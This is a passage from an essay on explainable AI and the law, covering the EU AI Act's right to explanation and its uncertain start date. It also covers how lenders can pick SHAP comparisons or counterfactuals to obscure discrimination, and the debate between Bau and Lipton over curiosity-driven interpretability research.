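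Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

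It is less clear when this right starts to apply. The Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). But under a 2026 amendment, the rules for the kind of high-risk systems that Article 86 covers don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The original proposal, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), postponed three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have formally applied since August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

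Under these rights, an explanation doesn't have to help the organisation's own staff, but most of the rights are still meant to lead to action. An applicant who learns that the bank recorded the wrong income can have it corrected. This fits Lipton's view that people who want to contest a decision need claims they can check.

Some people argue that opaque decisions by public authorities violate human dignity, even if an explanation would change nothing. On this view, an explanation can be worth having without leading to action. Bordt and colleagues mention that one reason to hold public authorities to this standard is that people can't choose a different authority. Such an explanation still has a purpose, and researchers can test whether people understand the reasons they receive.

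### When the explainer and the reader want different things

The most serious objection to legal rights of this kind is that the organisation giving the explanation may not want it to be useful. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. An engineer who explains a model to a colleague usually wants the colleague to find its faults, but a bank that has refused a loan benefits from giving an explanation that the applicant can't challenge, and it can often do so without lying.

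Suppose a lender gives one point for each £1,000 of income, subtracts 12 points if the applicant lives in a particular district, and requires 20 points for a loan. An applicant from that district with an income of £28,000 scores 16. She would have scored 28 in any other district, so the lender refused her because of her address. When the lender calculates the SHAP contributions of her income and address to her score, it can choose which other applicants to compare her with.

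| | All applicants | Applicants from her district |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | £32,000 | £30,000 |
| Share living in the district | 25% | 100% |
| Average score | 29 | 18 |
| Contribution of her income | −4 | −2 |
| Contribution of her address | −9 | 0 |
| Her score | 16 | 16 |

Both columns are correct, but a lender that fears a discrimination claim will prefer the second. The lender could also tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned £32,000. This counterfactual is true too, and it doesn't mention her address.

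With real models, a company has even more explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. A company can also choose the explanation method, its settings and the model itself. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. An outsider would struggle to prove that the company should have chosen the other model.

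An independent examiner could check whether an explanation fits the model only by running the model on cases she chooses. Bordt and colleagues argue that if she can do that, she should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly. In the example, she could submit the same application with a different address and see the score rise by 12 points.

This is a strong argument against relying on post-hoc explanations to expose discrimination, but a weaker one against the more basic information that the law requires. A lender that has to disclose which data it used can't easily hide an incorrect income figure from the applicant. Readable models may also be harder to manipulate, though Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on how they perform in adversarial settings.

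Companies may also decide that breaking the law is cheaper. Zhang calculates that the one-sentence rule would cost a retailer with 10 million customers $2.3 million a month, while a $20 million fine with a 10% chance of enforcement has an expected cost of $2 million. A mailed discount is probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but a lender could make the same calculation.

Bordt and colleagues treat medical diagnosis as partly cooperative, because the software company and the doctor both want the diagnosis to be right. But a company trying to sell its software also wants the hospital to trust it, which is why Lipton was suspicious of vendors' explanations. Bordt and colleagues want lawmakers to discuss openly what explanations are supposed to achieve, much as Lipton wanted researchers to.

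### Understanding before use

David Bau, a computer scientist who studies how neural networks work internally, argued in 2025 that nobody can predict which findings will prove useful. If so, funders who support only research with a foreseeable use will miss some of the most valuable discoveries. A reviewer in 2021 who insisted on a practical benefit might have rejected the lookup-table account of language models, which later led to methods for editing those models.

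People tend to remember such successes and forget the findings that led nowhere. To find out how often research driven by curiosity proves useful, someone would have to follow a large group of findings for years and record which ones people used. Researchers could still explore freely. If Bau is right, the record should contain many unplanned uses, and it would support his position better than a few famous examples do. But funders might look at the record too early and stop funding work that needed more time.

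Bau's position contradicts Lipton's only if an explanation must have a practical purpose. Lipton counted generating scientific hypotheses as a legitimate aim, so a researcher can use an explanation to form a hypothesis and then test it. But this defence works only for researchers who promise nothing more. Most of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified promised a practical benefit, so they need evidence of that benefit even if curiosity motivated the research.
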